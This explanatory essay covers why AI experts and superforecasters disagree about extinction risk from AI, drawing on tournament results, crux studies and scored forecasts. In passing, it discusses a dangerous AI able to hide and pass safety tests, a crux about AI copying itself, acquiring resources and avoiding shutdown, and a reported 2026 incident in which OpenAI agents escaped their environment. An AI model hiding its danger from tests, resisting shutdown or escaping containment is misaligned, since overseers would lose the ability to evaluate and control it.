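The AI passes, and Ana and Ben update in opposite directions without either making a mistake. Ana had given a dangerous AI a 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28% chance of passing, so her probability that this AI is dangerous falls to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.60) = 32%. Ben had given a dangerous AI a 92% chance of passing, so his probability rises to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.60) = 61%.

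The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp analyzed cases like this in 2014. If people agree on how likely a result is under each answer to the main question, the result has to move them all in the same direction. People can rationally move in opposite directions when the result also depends on something else they disagree about, such as an AI's ability to hide.

More tests would eventually lead Ana and Ben to agree, because the three kinds of AI pass at different rates. But suppose a dangerous AI that can hide passes exactly as often as a harmless one. After thousands of tests with a 60% pass rate, Ana and Ben can rule out only a dangerous AI that can't hide. Ana's probability of danger settles at 0.05 / 0.55 = 9%, and Ben's at 0.45 / 0.95 = 47%. They now make identical predictions about the next test, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would, but they disagree widely about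 the danger, though they agreed completely at first.

In 2016 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that this problem is fairly general. Even a little uncertainty about how evidence relates to the truth can leave people in wide disagreement after seeing unlimited evidence, depending on the form that uncertainty takes.

A lasting disagreement about AI doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. Discussion should narrow the disagreement most when people have seen different evidence, and much less when they started from different assumptions or interpret the same evidence differently.

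### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (Some of the institute's posts swap these figures, though a table in one of them lists answers from 88 superforecasters.) The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Everyone estimated the risk of human extinction from several causes and answered a selection of shorter-term questions.

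Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, recorded how one of the organizers described the four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
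4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants could win cash prizes for the comments and explanations their teammates found most useful, and bonuses for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. A bonus for an accurate forecast about 2100 would come too late to matter, so on distant questions participants also earned money by correctly predicting superforecasters' and experts' answers.

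These were the median probabilities that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which included a fall in the population to below 5,000:

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Gap in log odds | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log odds. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the narrowing came entirely from the experts, and the superforecasters moved slightly away from where the experts had started. Karger suggested that the experts may have been responding to news of growing attention to AI safety. The change passes a standard significance test only if the forecasts were independent, but the forecasters had spent months on teams together.

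Dropouts make the comparison less certain. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much, but this is a guess, since they had stopped answering.

Argument may have had more effect within the groups. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for "advanced AI" fell by 38% during the tournament. By the formula given earlier, chance alone would rarely produce so large a fall among about 33 people, but forecasters copying one another could. Among AI experts the standard deviation rose by 35%, but only nine of them answered. The superforecasters still had outliers on risk. In the first stage, one put the chance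 of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The group's final median was 0.0001%.

### Why so few minds changed

Some participants blamed the format. They argued through written comments, often with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another wondered whether starting in separate teams had made people tribal. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one common exchange, an expert cited a philosopher's estimate of the risk and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust it.

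The format can't be the whole explanation, because the same people agreed about some risks. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical probabilities, about 0.004%, that a natural cause such as an asteroid would end humanity by 2100. Scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts, and people broadly agree on how to use it, but there is no such record for AI.

People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk. This would make sense if forecasters had started with different beliefs about how fragile civilization is. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who start with different beliefs.

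Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face no risk of embarrassment. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

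The first of these findings fits the fragility explanation equally well. Someone who believes that civilization is fragile and that AI will become dangerous only after decades of progress has no reason to make unusual forecasts for the next two years. The overestimates are harder to explain that way. They also suggest that participants didn't know each other's views as well as Aumann's theorem requires, or well enough to learn from them.

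### The search for cruxes

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time only on AI. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. Both groups had eight weeks, background reading, video calls and moderators. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

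The catastrophe in question was extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, caused by AI before 2100.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Little of this small shift came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

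The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the risk if it did or didn't happen. These answers have to be consistent:

current estimate = q × (estimate if it happens) + (1 − q) × (estimate if it doesn't)

Here q is the person's probability that the event happens. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. This participant would lower their current 25% estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The current estimate is the weighted average of the other two, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

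The formula limits how much a crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement. Forecasters can't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction on average, because they would already have moved them. If two forecasters give the crux event the same probability, they should expect the gap between them in percentage points to stay the same on average, unless their estimates could cross. They can expect the crux to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely it is to happen. In the 2022 tournament, people who disagreed sharply about long-term risk had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts, so cruxes had little potential to narrow their disagreement.

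One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That figure partly depends on the scale used to measure disagreement. The skeptics gave the event about a 1% chance but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose it would raise a concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 30%. The gap between them would grow from 24.9 to 29 percentage points, but in log odds it would shrink from 5.8 to 3.7, because the skeptics' odds would rise about tenfold and the concerned participant's by less than a third.

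In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment. The incident resembles the kind of demonstration that the skeptics said would shift their views, but the crux also requires an evaluator to reach a conclusion about whether AI can copy itself and acquire resources.

The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants' estimates depended more on progress in alignment research, while the skeptics' estimates depended more on lethal technologies and on AI visibly seeking power. A war between major powers would also have greatly changed the concerned group's estimates. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities were weak cruxes. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would assume that trusted colleagues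 had learned something important.

The institute tested cruxes one at a time, but several events together could have a much larger effect. People may also be wrong about how they would react.

### What the two groups still disagreed about

The institute considered four explanations for the remaining gap. It found moderate evidence against the idea that participants hadn't engaged with or understood each other. Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well. Different short-term expectations explained little of the gap. The institute found more support for the other two explanations, different long-term expectations and different views of how the world works.

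Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they gave very different dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

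The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, so some of the agreement comes from the broader definition. But a longer horizon also narrowed the gap in the survey that followed the 2022 tournament, where the outcome was extinction at both dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and AI experts gave it 6%, assuming AGI by 2070. By 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%.

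These disagreements came from different starting points, or different priors in the terms of Aumann's theorem. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected something similar if AI became much more capable than people. The two groups were unlikely to learn any one thing by 2030 that would show them which starting point was better.

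The skeptics weren't complacent. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### What the scored forecasts revealed

By September 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made on four tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
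|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view if the outcomes are independent. But a general acceleration in AI would raise all four results together, so the combined evidence could be little stronger than a single ratio.

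The superforecasters could also cite their better results on the climate questions. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of clean hydrogen. The experts may therefore have been right about AI partly because they expected rapid progress in technology generally. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple prediction of no change.

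Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so neither side has much reason to defer to the other's estimate of extinction risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%.

Todd more recently compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by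 the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% in September.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that whatever they predicted within six months happened within six to 18 months. The delay is short in months, but it can triple the predicted time. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, "AGI within five years" would mean anything from five to 15 years. Todd also scored mostly benchmarks and revenue, where progress was fast. Most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on growth or employment.

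Events may also have settled one of LEAP's most divisive questions, whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution is validated, it will end that disagreement without either side having to persuade the other, but the same forecasters may still disagree just as much about other questions.

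Being wrong changed at least one forecaster's methods. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often predicted a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had stopped doing this by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

### Superforecasters' and experts' dates in 2022 and 2026

The largest apparent convergence between experts and superforecasters is in their timelines:

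| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| LEAP in 2026, AGI | 2047 | 2050 |

In 2022, superforecasters' median date was 14 years later than the experts', but in 2026 it was three years earlier. The gap also narrowed as a ratio. In 2022, superforecasters expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as experts did from the time of the forecast, and in 2026 about 0.9 times as long.

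However, the questions were different. Advanced AI in the 2022 tournament meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. LEAP's AGI has to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is probably harder. The superforecasters' date still moved 13 years earlier, so their timelines for any fixed level of AI probably shortened by even more. The experts' date moved four years later, but that may be because the target was harder, and their timelines for a fixed level of AI may also have shortened.

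LEAP's dates are also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, so both would be later without that assumption.

The panels differed too. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI in 2022, although their median of 2046 matched the median for all 23 or 24 experts who answered. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. LEAP's experts include many more economists and policy specialists, and a smaller share have ties to effective altruism. This change in who counted as an expert could have moved the experts' date later and closed part of the gap. Some superforecasters may have taken part in both exercises, but the medians come from different groups of people.

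Comparing the groups within each exercise avoids the difference in definitions, because both groups answered the same question each time. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group on either this question or the date of AGI. They had underestimated AI most, and learning from those mistakes is a plausible reason for the change.

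The size of the original gap is less certain. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and AI experts gave 20%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The same superforecasters had just given advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Under the stricter definition, neither group thought AGI was likely by 2070, and they disagreed much less.
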